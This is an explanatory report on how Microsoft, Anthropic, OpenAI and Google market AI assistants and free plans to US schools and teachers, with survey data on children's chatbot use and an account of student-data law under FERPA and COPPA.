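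Microsoft gave a franker reason for an earlier round of cuts. When it limited schools' storage in 2023, Armour (2023) wrote in *Microsoft 365 Education updates* that the growth in stored files was "not sustainable" from a cost perspective. She also cited security and carbon emissions, and said that 99.6% of schools were well below their limit. In the same post she announced the end of A1 Plus, a free plan Microsoft had created in 2015 to help schools move to its online services, but said A1 itself would stay free. Texas State University's *Program Updates in Microsoft 365 for Education* reproduces a similar assurance from Microsoft, that it "continues to be committed to providing Office 365 A1 to schools at no cost".

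The contents of A0 also suggest that Microsoft wants to cut costs. It is taking away email, shared files and Teams, which it has to store and run on its own computers. Desktop copies of Word and Excel run on the student's laptop and cost Microsoft very little. They are also the programs a student is most likely to want later at work, so Microsoft can save money and still let pupils get used to its software.

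mailbox's *Microsoft Education in schools and universities* (2026) takes a harsher view, describing A1 as a way to entice schools that then face rising prices. The company sells a rival email service, so it gains if schools leave Microsoft. But the order of events does match the pattern that Farrell and Klemperer called "bargain-then-ripoff". Schools moved their accounts, files and lessons to a free service, the company assured them in 2023 that the basic plan would stay free, and three years later it announced the plan's end.

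That does not prove that Microsoft intended this from the start. A company planning to exploit its customers would not usually wait so long or give them almost 14 months' notice. Microsoft's costs may also have grown. Google has cut back too, replacing unlimited school storage with a shared 100 terabytes in 2022.

Who pays also differs from the usual theory about Generation Alpha, in which companies recover their costs from former pupils. Here the school will pay while the pupils are still there. This affects Copilot too. Microsoft offers Teach and the Study and Learn Agent at no extra cost, but only to schools with a Microsoft licence, and once A1 is gone, schools will have to pay for staff licences.

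How much Microsoft can charge will depend on how easily districts can leave. A district that already has Google accounts could move its pupils' email to Gmail within a school year, though it would still have to transfer files and retrain some staff. A district that runs everything on Windows and Teams would find leaving much harder, and is more likely to pay what Microsoft charges.

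## Anthropic: reaching schools through their teachers

Anthropic has no school contracts like the ones whose prices Microsoft is about to raise. It sells no laptops, email or classroom software, so districts don't get Claude as part of a package they already have. It also bars everyone under 18 from Claude and uses age-checking services to enforce the ban. That excludes all of Generation Alpha, whose oldest members turn 18 in 2028, so for now Anthropic can reach these children only through adults.

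The one exception may be MagicSchool, which pupils can use if their school allows it. The District Filing, a newsletter about school technology, reports that MagicSchool sends requests to models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, depending on the task. If some pupils' requests go to Anthropic, those pupils are getting answers from its models without a Claude account, and probably without knowing it.

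Benjamin Riley, who runs the think tank Cognitive Resonance, was puzzled that Anthropic wanted to be in schools at all. In *Why is Claude for Teachers?*, he pointed out that the company had done well by selling AI to businesses while its rivals chased individual users, and that schools offer very little money. But teachers may be more like Anthropic's usual customers than Riley allows. They are professionals who have to produce a lot of documents, and many work for districts with thousands of staff.

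### The Teach For All partnership

Teach For All's member organisations recruit people to teach for two years. Under the partnership Anthropic announced in January 2026, current and former teachers can take six live online classes on how to use AI and Claude. They can also join a WhatsApp community where members swap prompts and ideas every day. Those who want to go further can apply to Claude Lab, which gives them the paid Claude Pro and monthly meetings with Anthropic staff. According to Anthropic, more than 530 people attended the first classes in November 2025, and Claude Lab received over 200 applications in four days.

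Many of these teachers use Claude to build small programs. Claude can write an app, a game or an interactive chart from a plain-language description, so teachers don't need to know how to program. A teacher in Liberia who was new to AI made an interactive course on climate within weeks of the training.

Sean McWeeney, a teacher in Britain, had never written code either. In Sarlin and Kornell's *Teachers as Builders*, a podcast interview, he described making a tool to help his school mark essays. Students got marks and feedback and redrafted their work, and McWeeney then changed the tool after seeing how it had gone. He said a software company could not have made changes that fast, and he liked that the teachers owned the result.

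In return, the teachers are supposed to influence Claude. Teach For All says they take part in live design sessions and talk directly with Anthropic's product team, and Anthropic says that members of Claude Lab can inform its product plans. It is hard to tell how much influence they have had. Teach For All's *Teaching at the Edge of Tomorrow* (2026), the announcement of an online showcase in July, says that a Bangladeshi researcher's tool for finding gaps in pupils' learning "caught the attention of engineers at Anthropic", but doesn't mention any resulting change to Claude.

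### What the 1.5 million figure counts

The 1.5 million students that Anthropic mentioned had 14,800 teachers in 2025, or about one for every 100 students, according to Teach For All's *Our Approach to Measuring Impact*. These teachers were partway through two-year placements. Most of the "more than 100,000 teachers and alumni" in Anthropic's announcement had already finished theirs. The network had 106,000 alumni, some of whom no longer teach.

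All 1.5 million students would have a teacher who used Claude only if all 14,800 teachers took up the offer. So far, few people in the network have. Teach For All's *AI community* puts the programme's membership at more than 1,750, about 1.5% of the network's teachers and alumni. If every member were a current teacher with 100 students, they would teach about 175,000 students. The true number is probably lower, because alumni and office staff can also join.

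The programme's community has grown from just over 1,000 members in January. Its members also seem active, since they have to attend at least one live session every three months and share something they have tried in class. The July showcase featured a lesson-planning assistant that a Nigerian teacher's colleagues now use across his network, and a coaching platform that a Kenyan school leader built with no coding experience.

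The organiser supplied these examples, which come from the keenest members. Maruf Hasan, a Bangladeshi teacher who appeared on the podcast with McWeeney, had been making AI tools for his students as a hobby before he joined. None of the examples includes a measure of what students learned.

Stephen Jull, who leads Teach For All's work on AI, said on the podcast that the first phase of the pilot was over and that the network would work with other AI companies too. Teach For All's *Harnessing Collective Leadership to shape the future of AI and Technology* names OpenAI and Google among the companies the network wants to influence. Its test for every project is whether the work can continue "without creating new dependencies". A teacher who learns to build classroom games with Claude can probably build them with Gemini, so the training may pass that test more easily than a tool that relies on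 Claude to mark each essay.

### Who gets Claude for Teachers

Claude for Teachers is the company's main offer to American schools. It is open to K–12 staff, including librarians, counsellors and coaches. They sign up with a school email address and upload proof of their job, such as a staff ID or a pay stub. An outside firm, Goodstack, checks the proof, usually within a day, according to Anthropic's *Getting started with Claude for Teachers*. Teachers in other countries can't join, and neither can students, even those who are 18.

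Teachers get most of the features of Claude Pro, including Cowork, an agent that can carry out multi-step jobs and save the finished files on the teacher's computer. Anthropic limits use for each five-hour period and each week. Riley found that access to Fable, then Anthropic's most advanced model, lasted only three days, and that he used up his allowance in half an hour. However, he had asked it to play an old text adventure game, which is not a typical task for a teacher.

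The main addition for schools links Claude to a database from Learning Commons, the education arm of Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan's philanthropic organisation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. The database holds the academic standards of all 50 states, the smaller skills that make up each standard, and the order in which students usually learn them. Claude can also draw on two established curricula, Illustrative Mathematics and OpenSciEd.

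Teachers can also connect Claude to other classroom software. Eedi, for example, writes questions that reveal what a student has misunderstood, and TeachFX gives teachers feedback on recordings of their lessons. Some of the connected firms, such as Brisk Teaching and MagicSchool, compete with Claude by selling their own AI tools to teachers. Claude can also work with Google Drive and Microsoft 365, so a teacher in a Google district can use it without moving any files.

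At launch, Anthropic offered a free year to anyone who signed up by 30 June 2027. On 13 November 2026, it replaced this with a single end date of 30 July 2028. Nobody loses free access by this change, because even the last people to sign up would originally have had it only until the end of June 2028. But everyone's free access will now end at the same time, in the middle of the summer holidays and a few weeks before a new school year.

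Anthropic has not announced what, if anything, teachers will pay after that. In *Anthropic Launches Claude for Teachers. Why Some Critics Are Concerned* (Langreo, 2026), Drew Bent, the company's education lead, said it hoped to keep the product free. "Our education team doesn't have revenue goals," he said. That may well be true of the team, but others at Anthropic could still decide to charge.

### Planning a lesson with Claude

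Suppose a seventh-grade maths teacher in Ohio has to introduce proportional relationships, such as the link between the number of tickets and the total price. The teacher tells Claude the grade, the subject and how far the class has got in the unit. Claude looks up Ohio's standard and the earlier skills it depends on, such as working with equivalent ratios. It then drafts a lesson plan and a worksheet.

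The teacher might add that five students struggled with ratios last year, two are still learning English and several are ahead. Claude can then write a different version of the worksheet for each group. It can also write an exit ticket, a very short quiz for the last few minutes of the lesson, along with an answer key. The teacher checks and corrects all of this before taking it into class.

With Cowork, the teacher could hand over the whole job and come back to finished slides, worksheets and a quiz. The agent can also repeat a task on a schedule. In one of Anthropic's examples, it reads the day's exit tickets, with students' names removed, at four o'clock every afternoon while the teacher drives home, and adapts the next day's plan to what the students have understood.

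That promise fits poorly with Anthropic's answer to its critics. A spokesperson told Straight Arrow that the company does not want teachers to have Claude work on plans "without their involvement and agency" (*Big tech pitches AI for teacher burnout. Educators call it a Band-Aid*). A teacher can still read the revised plan in the morning, but one who is short of time may use it without reading it.

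Martina Meijer, an elementary school teacher in Brooklyn, thinks planning lessons is valuable in itself. "I would argue that the act of writing the lesson plan is the lesson," she told Straight Arrow, because it makes teachers think about the children in front of them. Her objection applies more to using AI for the first draft of a lesson plan than for extra worksheets. A teacher with 30 students may know what each group needs and still not have time to write three versions of a worksheet.

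### How good the plans are

Riley tried the ready-made prompt for planning a lesson and told Langreo that the product looked no different from what OpenAI and Google offer. He also asked for a lesson on the civil rights movement and got what he called a "completely anodyne" structure that only an expert teacher could make work. When he added that he taught in a conservative state where many parents supported Donald Trump, Claude, in its reasoning, kept the lesson away from current politics. Riley thought this was itself a political choice. Some teachers would call it sensible caution, but Claude had still made a decision that teachers might want to make themselves.

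Dylan Kane, a middle school maths teacher in Colorado, doubted that the link to state standards mattered much. He told Langreo that teachers need to know how a standard builds on last year's work and how to break it into manageable pieces. He said Claude and its rivals are already fairly good at this when a teacher prompts them well, but mediocre when someone just asks for a lesson on a standard.

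Kane had not tried Claude for Teachers, and the Learning Commons database contains the kind of information he was describing. Sandra Liu Huang, who runs Learning Commons, said that without it "AI is guessing on those connections versus knowing". Her organisation and Anthropic found in their own research that language models were more useful with the database. Both have an interest in that result, although the idea is plausible. Experienced teachers like Kane probably gain the least, since they can already write a good prompt. New teachers gain more, but Kane worries that they could come to rely on Claude before they learn to plan a lesson themselves.

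Anthropic is testing Claude for Teachers in Detroit, where teachers were already using Claude, according to KEYT's *Anthropic unveils Claude for Teachers, joining OpenAI and Google*, a story by the education news site Chalkbeat. The company planned to train teachers at a handful of schools this school year. Anthropic is evaluating its own product, and the study covers teachers' well-being and practice, so it will not show whether their students learn more.

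### Teachers first, districts second

Anthropic's approach annoyed some people who run technology for school districts. At launch, only individual teachers could sign up, and the company encouraged them through its examples to upload class lists, test data and attendance records. Mark Racine, a former technology leader for Boston's public schools, told Langreo that he welcomed the competition but not the decision to "completely skip over the role of district leaders".

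School administrator Joe Phillips blocked the product altogether and explained why in *Anthropic Launched Claude for Teachers. We Blocked It for Our District*. He called Claude one of the best AI models available. But he said a district has to treat student data in an unapproved tool much like a data breach, and that teachers could cause such an incident while using Claude exactly as Anthropic suggested. He wrote that Google and OpenAI had asked him and other district leaders to criticise their plans before launching big school projects, and that he saw little sign Anthropic had done the same.

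He also described a sales method he had seen many times, in which "governance becomes the upsell instead of the foundation". A company gives teachers free accounts and waits until hundreds of them use the product. It then tells the district to buy the expensive version if it wants any control.

Anthropic responded within weeks. On 28 August it launched a version for districts and changed its examples to use data without students' names. The table compares the two kinds of account, using Anthropic's current terms.

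| | Teacher's own account | District's account |
|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the terms | The teacher | The district, once for everyone |
| How teachers sign in | Their own Claude login, with a school email address | The district's usual login |
| Who chooses the features | The teacher | District administrators |
| Whether the district can read chats | No | Yes, if it turns this on |
| Data that identifies students | Only if the district has authorised it | The district decides |
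| Price until 30 July 2028 | Free | Free |

Anthropic has followed every step of the method that Phillips described except the last, since the district version is free. When a district joins, teachers who already signed up with its email addresses move into the district's account, according to Anthropic's *Claude for Teachers, now available for U.S. K-12 schools and districts* (2026). Administrators can then see how many people use Claude in each school. By July 2028, a district could have two years of evidence that its staff depend on the product, and Anthropic could ask it to pay.

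Straight Arrow reports that New York City employs roughly 81,000 teachers, so each $1 in monthly fees per teacher would cost the city about $972,000 a year.

### Universities and national programmes

Anthropic approached universities more than a year before it launched a product for American schoolteachers. In April 2025, it introduced Claude for Education, a version of Claude for a whole campus. Northeastern University, the London School of Economics and Champlain College were early users, according to Borgmann's *Anthropic Launches Claude for Education*.

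Claude for Education's best-known feature is learning mode, in which Claude asks questions instead of giving answers. A student who is stuck on a calculus problem might have to say which rule applies and why before Claude helps with the next step. Google's Guided Learning, which came out four months later, works similarly. Anthropic's other suggestions for students included drafting literature reviews with proper citations, as Spaces4Learning's *Anthropic Introduces Claude for Education* (2025) reported, though many lecturers would want students to do that themselves.

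Outside the United States, Anthropic has also worked with governments. In Iceland, it announced that it would bring Claude to "teachers across the nation" and called the project one of the world's first comprehensive national pilots of AI in education. The pilot included only a small share of the country's teachers, and Google also took part. *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education*, an article from ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions, reports that about 260 teachers in upper secondary and vocational schools were to get Claude between October 2025 and April 2026, while around 300 teachers of younger children were to get Gemini. That was 14% of upper secondary and vocational teachers and 5% of teachers of younger children.

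Google also started with an advantage in Iceland, because many schools there already used Google Classroom. Google's *Transforming Nordic classrooms through responsible AI partnerships* describes the Gemini pilot as building on that use.

The programme in Rwanda reaches learners more directly. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a partnership with the Rwandan government and ALX, an African company that trains people for technology jobs. They are introducing Chidi, a study companion that runs on Claude. Rwanda's ministries are using it in the national education system, and ALX is offering it to its students, who include university graduates and young professionals. Anthropic expects Chidi to reach hundreds of thousands of people across Africa, though many of them may never learn that it runs on Claude.

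### What Anthropic can gain from teachers

Anthropic's free offer fits the economists' account of switching costs better than Google's in one respect, because teachers who build up lesson plans and scheduled tasks in Claude, or their districts, may have to decide in 2028 whether to pay for it. Anthropic could therefore earn its money back much sooner than a company that waits for pupils to grow up. Privacy advocates told Straight Arrow that this is often the purpose of a free version.

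But Anthropic has also made it fairly easy for teachers to switch to another assistant. Its open-source teaching skills work with any company's language model, according to its partner Learning Commons. Its free course for teachers also applies to any assistant, and teachers can keep their finished lesson plans as ordinary files. These choices suggest that Anthropic's only aim is not to lock teachers in, though as a newcomer to schools it also benefits from easy switching.

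The company gains goodwill too. It helps fund the teacher academy of the American Federation of Teachers, and in November it accepted safeguards the union had demanded, as Sparks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Agrees to Protections for Teachers Who Use Claude*. Keeping children off Claude has also spared it most of the criticism Google faced over Gemini in 2026.

Meijer is unimpressed by the free offer: "We're training their models for free, and they're telling us it's a gift." Anthropic's terms bar it from training its models on what teachers type into Claude for Teachers. Her complaint fits the Teach For All programme a little better, since its members give Anthropic product advice that a company would normally pay for. In exchange they get training and, in Claude Lab, a subscription.

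Anthropic's approach can't give children the habit of using Claude. When a teacher plans lessons with it, students see only the resulting worksheet. Jean Rogers of Fairplay argues that teachers' use of AI still makes it seem normal in schools. If she is right, Google and OpenAI will benefit first, because a 14-year-old can use Gemini or ChatGPT but not Claude.

That will start to change in 2028, when the oldest members of Generation Alpha finish high school. Anthropic will be able to offer them Claude as they turn 18, including through universities that have Claude for Education. By then, some of them will have used Gemini on their school accounts for four years.

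## OpenAI's position and what teachers and students use

Many of those students will also have used ChatGPT, the assistant American children use most, although OpenAI does not supply it to pupils through their schools. Axios left OpenAI out of its January headline because the story covered that week's announcements from three rivals. OpenAI had launched its own product for teachers two months earlier.

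### What OpenAI offers schools

ChatGPT for Teachers is a free workspace for staff at US K–12 schools. When it launched in November 2025, it offered unlimited messages, web search, file uploads and image generation, and it could import lesson plans from Google Drive or Microsoft 365, according to OpenAI's *A free version of ChatGPT built for teachers* (2025). Teachers can tell it to remember their grade level, curriculum and preferred format. District leaders could put all their staff into one managed workspace from the start. Anthropic added that feature to Claude for Teachers six weeks after Claude for Teachers launched.

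OpenAI first promised free access until June 2027. It said the price might change after that, though it wanted to keep the product affordable. By late August 2026, six weeks after Anthropic entered the market, OpenAI had extended free access until June 2028, according to its *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026). Anthropic's free period ends a month later, so teachers who use both products may learn what each will cost at about the same time.

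The first group of districts had nearly 150,000 teachers and other staff. In August, OpenAI said it was adding 55 school systems, including four of the country's 20 largest districts. It now counts more than 100 school organisations in 30 states, with over 300,000 educators and staff. Two of the partners it listed as new, Humble Independent School District in Texas and Township High School District 211 in Illinois, were already on its November list. The 300,000 also include staff who don't teach. A department chair at District 211 said the district had trained everyone "from librarians and maintenance staff to switchboard operators".

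Universities can buy a discounted version called ChatGPT Edu. OpenAI also works with education ministries abroad, including those of Estonia and Greece. eMarketer thinks OpenAI wants ChatGPT to become the default assistant for national school systems.

### A version for teenagers

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI released ChatGPT for Teens, for people aged 13 to 17. OpenAI automatically places users in it if they give an age in that range or if its system estimates that they are under 18, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the company does not verify ages. Adults placed in the teen version by mistake can leave it by proving their age. The teen version works on free and paid personal plans, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Announces ChatGPT for Teens With Built-In Safeguards and Learning Prompts* (2026).

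OpenAI relies on Study Mode, its equivalent of Google's Guided Learning. When a student seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, the student sees a reminder suggesting a switch to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set "Study Hours", such as four to six o'clock on school days, when Study Mode is on by default. Teachers can't set these hours because the school doesn't control the account.

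OpenAI says the teen version is for learning outside the classroom and that educators should control how AI works in class. This position spared the company the kind of dispute Google was having that month over its default settings, because districts had nothing to switch off. It also leaves schools with little influence over the assistant their students use most.

### Which chatbots teenagers use

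The most detailed figures on chatbot brands come from the nonpartisan Pew Research Center, which surveyed 1,458 American teenagers aged 13 to 17 between 25 September and 9 October 2025. The 64% who used chatbots saw a list of six and marked the ones they "ever use". *Teens, Social Media and AI Chatbots 2025* (Faverio and Sidoti, 2025) reported that more than twice as many used ChatGPT as any other. The table shows these results beside those for adults from Pew's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026).

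| Chatbot | Ages 13–17, autumn 2025 | Ages 13–14 only | US adults, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 59% | 51% | 44% |
| Gemini | 23% | 20% | 24% |
| Meta AI | 20% | 17% | 14% |
| Copilot | 14% | 12% | 17% |
| Claude | 3% | 2% | 6% |

The 13- and 14-year-olds were all born in 2010 or later, so they belong to Generation Alpha. They used every chatbot a little less than older teenagers did, but the order of popularity was the same.

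Gemini is almost equally common among teenagers and adults, while ChatGPT is more common among teenagers. This suggests that school accounts have not made Gemini unusually popular with young people, but the evidence is weak because the surveys were four months apart and many adults have other reasons to use Gemini, such as having it at work.

About 45 teenagers in the sample, or 3%, reported using Claude. Anthropic bars minors from using it, so these teenagers were either breaking the rules or mistaken about which chatbot they had used.

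Because the question was about "ever" using a chatbot, a teenager who tried Gemini twice counts the same as one who uses it every evening. But the answers show that many teenagers use more than one chatbot. Among those who use any, 92% use ChatGPT and 36% use Gemini, according to the full results from Pew Research Center (2025). Even if the 8% who don't use ChatGPT all used Gemini, another 28% would have to use both, so at least three-quarters of Gemini's teenage users also use ChatGPT.

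### Which one they use most

Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) comes closer to measuring preference. The research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 from 18 to 26 March 2026, inviting them through parents on its survey panel. It asked which AI tool they used most often and let them answer in their own words. ChatGPT came first with 40%, followed by Google with 24%. Microsoft Copilot had 2% and Claude 1%. Another 4% named an educational tool, such as Khanmigo or MagicSchool, or mentioned their school's AI.

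Google's 24% includes its search summaries and Google Lens, which identifies things in pictures, so Gemini's own share must be lower. Common Sense Media gives the percentages as shares of all children in its text, but as shares of the 1,032 who use AI in its chart. If the chart is right, about 34% of all children mainly use ChatGPT and about 21% mainly use something from Google.

Google may still reach more children than OpenAI. In the same survey, 75% had seen or used AI summaries in search results and 67% had used a chatbot. Most of those summaries presumably came from Google. But a child who sees a summary while searching has not chosen an assistant the way a child who opens ChatGPT has.

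Few children seem strongly attached to any assistant. In a separate survey of 1,211 people aged 9 to 17, only 4% named ChatGPT as the one platform they couldn't live without, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). Among those aged 9 to 12, 66% chose YouTube, as did 32% of teenagers. A homework tool would struggle to match YouTube on this question, and people can keep using a tool for years without feeling attached to it. Still, the result gives OpenAI little reason to assume its young users will stay.

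The same survey found that 36% of nine-year-olds and 55% of eleven-year-olds had used an AI chatbot or companion. The most popular chatbots require users to be at least 13, so the institute treats this as evidence that age limits don't work. But some of these children may have been following the rules, since Google lets younger children use Gemini through a school account or with a parent's permission.

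### What teachers do and what worries them

Six in ten American teachers used AI for work and three in ten used it at least weekly, according to earlier research that Ash and Senseman cite in *Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use*. For Ash and Senseman's own study, the polling firm Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation asked 2,069 public school teachers whether school leaders had given them guidance on using AI for ten tasks. The survey ran from 9 February to 2 March 2026.

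Only 18% of teachers had received formal guidance on any of the tasks, while 48% had only informal guidance, such as spoken advice, and 34% had none. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026) combines the last two groups when it reports that 82% lacked formal guidance. The gaps varied by task. About seven in ten teachers had no guidance on using AI for one-to-one tutoring, and a similar share had none on using it to get feedback on their own teaching, according to Axios' *AI's education explosion leaves teachers in the dark*, published in May. Teachers in wealthier schools were more likely to get help.

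AI companies can benefit when schools offer teachers no advice. A teacher may instead take a free course from Google or Microsoft, or join a session run by OpenAI, and will probably practise on that company's assistant.

The public broadcaster NPR and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 545 K–12 teachers, and nearly three in four thought AI would matter more for education than the internet or computers had, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). In September, when large districts were restricting AI, Axios' *AI backlash comes to the classroom* reported that 55% of teachers in the same poll said students mostly used AI as a shortcut to avoid work, 54% said it made critical thinking harder to develop, and 57% said it made it harder to tell what students knew.

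Ipsos' *Teachers concerned about the impact of AI on students' critical thinking* reports a margin of error of five percentage points, so teachers are roughly evenly divided on these questions, perhaps with a small majority worried. K-12 Dive reported that 78% still wanted responsible AI use in the curriculum, but only one in three said their school had a formal policy for students.

Students describe their own use more favourably. The research organisation NORC surveyed 1,017 teenagers between 30 April and 14 May 2026 for Common Sense Media's *Schoolwork and Skills That Matter* (2026). Seven in ten used AI for schoolwork. Of those, 25% said they sometimes handed in an AI answer unchanged, and 31% rewrote one to sound like their own work. But 43% used AI to check work they had finished, and 40% to get feedback on an answer they had written first. Students could choose several of these, so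 the same teenager may both copy answers and use AI to check finished work.

Teenagers may copy more than they admit. When Pew asked them about other students, 59% said that cheating with AI happened at least somewhat often at their school (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, *How Teens Use and View AI*, 2026).

### Access, training, use and preference

All these surveys count AI of every brand, so they can't show which company is ahead among teachers. The companies' own figures don't show this either, because they mix how many people have access to an assistant, how many have had training, how many use it regularly, and how many prefer it to its rivals.

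If a district gave 1,000 teachers accounts for an AI assistant, perhaps 300 would attend a training session, 200 would use the assistant in a typical week and 90 would use it more than any other. The company that makes it could truthfully say that it reaches 1,000 teachers, even if 400 of them preferred a rival's assistant.

| Company | Headline figure | What it counts | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
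| OpenAI | Over 300,000 educators and staff | People offered free access and training | How many use ChatGPT or have finished any training |
| Google | Over 150 million students and teachers | Users of Google Classroom worldwide | How many have Gemini, and how many use it |
| Microsoft | 92% of students and education leaders | People who have used any company's AI for school | How many use Copilot |
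| Anthropic | Over 100,000 teachers and alumni, and 1.5 million students | The Teach For All network and the children it teaches | How many teachers use Claude |

Access figures are usually the largest because signing one district adds thousands of people at once. Google's figure of 150 million counts Classroom users, including some whose districts have kept Gemini off. Anthropic has the widest gap between the number of people it could reach and the roughly 1,750 who have joined.

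Training figures are often targets. The teacher academy run by the American Federation of Teachers aims to train 400,000 educators over five years. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all help fund it, so each can cite the same figure. For the summer of 2026, OpenAI gave a more concrete figure of more than 1,600 participants in its hands-on sessions. After the first session, 96% of participants said they planned to apply what they had learned within 30 days, but OpenAI did not report how many did.

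Figures for regular use are harder to find. OpenAI reported that educators sent more than 1.9 million messages about time-saving tasks between 1 January and 16 July 2026, including 900,000 about report cards and progress reports and 800,000 about lesson planning. If the 150,000 staff in the first group of districts had sent them all, each would have sent about 13, or roughly one every two weeks. The real average could be higher, because the total covers only messages about time-saving tasks, or lower, because teachers in other districts may have sent some of them. A few enthusiasts probably sent a large share.

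ChatGPT leads in the surveys of children, which are the only sources that measure preference. Google is ahead in school accounts that pupils can use, because OpenAI doesn't offer any. Microsoft also has many school accounts, but very few children name Copilot as the AI they use most.

### School accounts and personal phones

Most children use AI on their own devices. In the March survey, 78% used it on a personal phone, computer or tablet and 44% on a school device. The difference was smaller among AI users aged 9 to 12, of whom 64% used their own device and 47% a school one. Among those aged 16 and 17, 94% used their own. School may therefore be where many children first use an assistant, and their own devices become more important as they grow up.

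Knowing that a pupil used a school device doesn't show whether they used a school account, though. A pupil can open ChatGPT on a school Chromebook if the district doesn't block it, or use a school Gemini account on a phone. None of these results shows how much children use the assistants their schools have given them.

Students often get around school blocks on AI tools by using their own devices. In NORC's survey, 44% of teenagers who used AI for schoolwork had found a tool blocked on a school network or device. Of those, 59%, or about a quarter of all teenagers who used AI for schoolwork, had then used a personal device instead.

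The popularity of ChatGPT suggests that a school account is not enough to win a child's loyalty. Google had offered Gemini to American teenagers through schools for more than a year before Pew's survey, wherever administrators allowed it. Yet far more teenagers used ChatGPT, which they had to find for themselves. Most of those who used Gemini also used ChatGPT, so using Gemini had not locked them in to Google.

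Early habits may be working in OpenAI's favour. ChatGPT became famous in late 2022, a year before Google let teenagers use its assistant even on personal accounts. Many students learned to use ChatGPT before their school offered them anything else, and they may have stayed with it partly out of habit. They may also think it is better, or use it because their friends do, but the surveys did not collect their reasons.

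Pew and Common Sense Media also conducted their surveys of brands before children got the Gemini tab in August 2026, so the results come too early to judge Google's latest efforts. A ten-year-old who starts with that tab has no earlier ChatGPT habit, so if Google's approach works, the next surveys should show Gemini gaining on ChatGPT among the youngest children first, especially in districts that have turned the tab on.

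### Whether school users become customers

No company has published the share of former school users who go on to pay for the same assistant, which is the figure that matters most to the commercial argument. Few people could have made that switch yet. American high schools could first give Gemini to teenage students in June 2024, so only the classes of 2025 and 2026 have used it at school and graduated. The oldest of those graduates are about 19, and some have had free offers as college students, which delays any decision to pay.

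Google is in the best position to count how many graduates buy a subscription within a year or two, because it runs the tool they use to transfer their work.

Even that number would not be enough, because some graduates would have bought a Google plan anyway. A fair test would compare students whose districts turned Gemini on with students whose districts left it off but who were alike in other ways, such as family income. Matching them would be difficult because districts that adopt AI early may be richer or keener on technology. In Pew's survey, 62% of teenagers in households earning at least $75,000 used ChatGPT, compared with 52% of those in households earning less, so income is linked to which assistants teenagers use.

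If OpenAI or Anthropic starts charging teachers in 2028, the number who pay, or whose districts pay for them, will be an earlier test of how much the product is worth to them.

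## Student data and the agreements with the teachers' union

Whether a student uses a school account or a personal one also affects who controls their chat data. The district's contract and the federal law on education records cover chats on a school account, while mainly the company's own terms cover those on a personal account.

### What FERPA and COPPA require

FERPA, passed in 1974, generally requires schools that receive federal education money to get a parent's written consent before giving anyone outside the school identifiable information from a pupil's records. The right to consent passes to the pupil at 18 or on starting college.

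Districts can't ask thousands of parents to approve every piece of software, so they usually rely on the law's "school official" exception. It lets a district share student records with a company that needs them to do work school staff would otherwise do. The district must keep direct control over how the company uses and stores the records. The company may use them only for that work and generally can't pass them on.

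Districts normally establish this control through a contract. Anthropic's promises to a teacher don't give the district that control, which caused a problem for Claude for Teachers. When the product launched in July 2026, Anthropic said it protected student information in compliance with FERPA (Education Week, 2026). In August, according to *Microsoft Agrees to New Student Privacy Protections for AI* (Sparks, 2026), the company clarified that teachers who uploaded students' work might still violate the law without their district's approval.

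FERPA is hard to enforce. Parents can't sue under it, and its main penalty, the loss of federal funding, falls on the school instead of the company. The Education Department is not known to have imposed that penalty in the law's first fifty years. A company that wrongly shares student records can, though, lose access to a school's records for at least five years.

COPPA requires companies to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal data online from a child under 13, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek more than $50,000 for each violation. The FTC's guidance lets a school consent on parents' behalf if the company uses the data only for the school's educational purposes, so a school can't consent to a company using an eight-year-old's chats for advertising.

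The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave companies until April 2026 to comply with most of the changes. Companies can no longer keep children's data indefinitely and must have a written policy on how long they keep it. The rule now covers biometric data such as voiceprints. Companies need separate parental consent to share a child's data unless the sharing is integral to the service. The FTC said that sharing data to train AI is not integral to the service.

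The FTC had also proposed writing the school consent exception into the rule, but did not do so because the Education Department planned to revise its FERPA regulations. School consent therefore still rests on guidance. In *Microsoft’s move in the AI school debate* (2026), Gioino notes that COPPA is more than two decades older than generative AI and does not address how companies train models.

### One pupil's chat on two accounts

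Suppose a fifteen-year-old uses Gemini on her school account to help write a personal essay about her parents' divorce. Google stores the chat on the district's behalf and says it does not use the chat to train its models. The district's administrator decides how long Gemini keeps it. In 2025 the choices were three, 18 or 36 months, and a district could keep copies longer in Google Vault. The student might delete the chat from her history while the district still has a copy.

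Similarly, when a student signs in to Copilot Chat with a school login, Microsoft handles the chat on the school's behalf and doesn't use it to train its underlying models. Microsoft calls this enterprise data protection.

If she opens ChatGPT on her phone instead, OpenAI holds the chat and the district has no control over it. Under OpenAI's general rules for personal accounts in 2025, the company could train its models on a chat unless the user had opted out. OpenAI kept the chat until the user deleted it, then normally removed its copy within 30 days.

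Google was more cautious with teenagers' personal accounts. In 2025 it kept their Gemini chats for about three days unless the teenagers turned on their activity history. If they did, Google could use the chats to improve its models and kept them for 18 months by default, or up to three years if a human reviewer had seen them.

The school account gives this pupil more protection from the company but less privacy from her school. A district employee can search her chats in Vault, including any about the divorce, which she may not want anyone at school to read. Which terms apply depends more on the account than on the device, so ChatGPT's personal terms still apply if she opens her own account on a school Chromebook.

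### Moving files at graduation

Schools usually close a pupil's account some time after graduation, so pupils have to move anything they want to keep. Google's transfer tool copies email, Drive files and photos to a personal Google account if the administrator allows it. The pupil enters the personal account's email address, confirms it with a code and chooses what to copy. A Gemini chat is not an email, Drive file or photo, so the tool presumably doesn't copy it unless the pupil has saved it as a document.

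The loss of FERPA protection that Axios warned about affects the copies in the graduate's own account, which fall under Google's consumer terms. FERPA covers records that a school, or a company working for it, keeps about a pupil, so the originals remain covered until the district deletes them. If the graduate later asks Gemini on that account to turn an old essay into a college application, Google's consumer terms cover that chat too.

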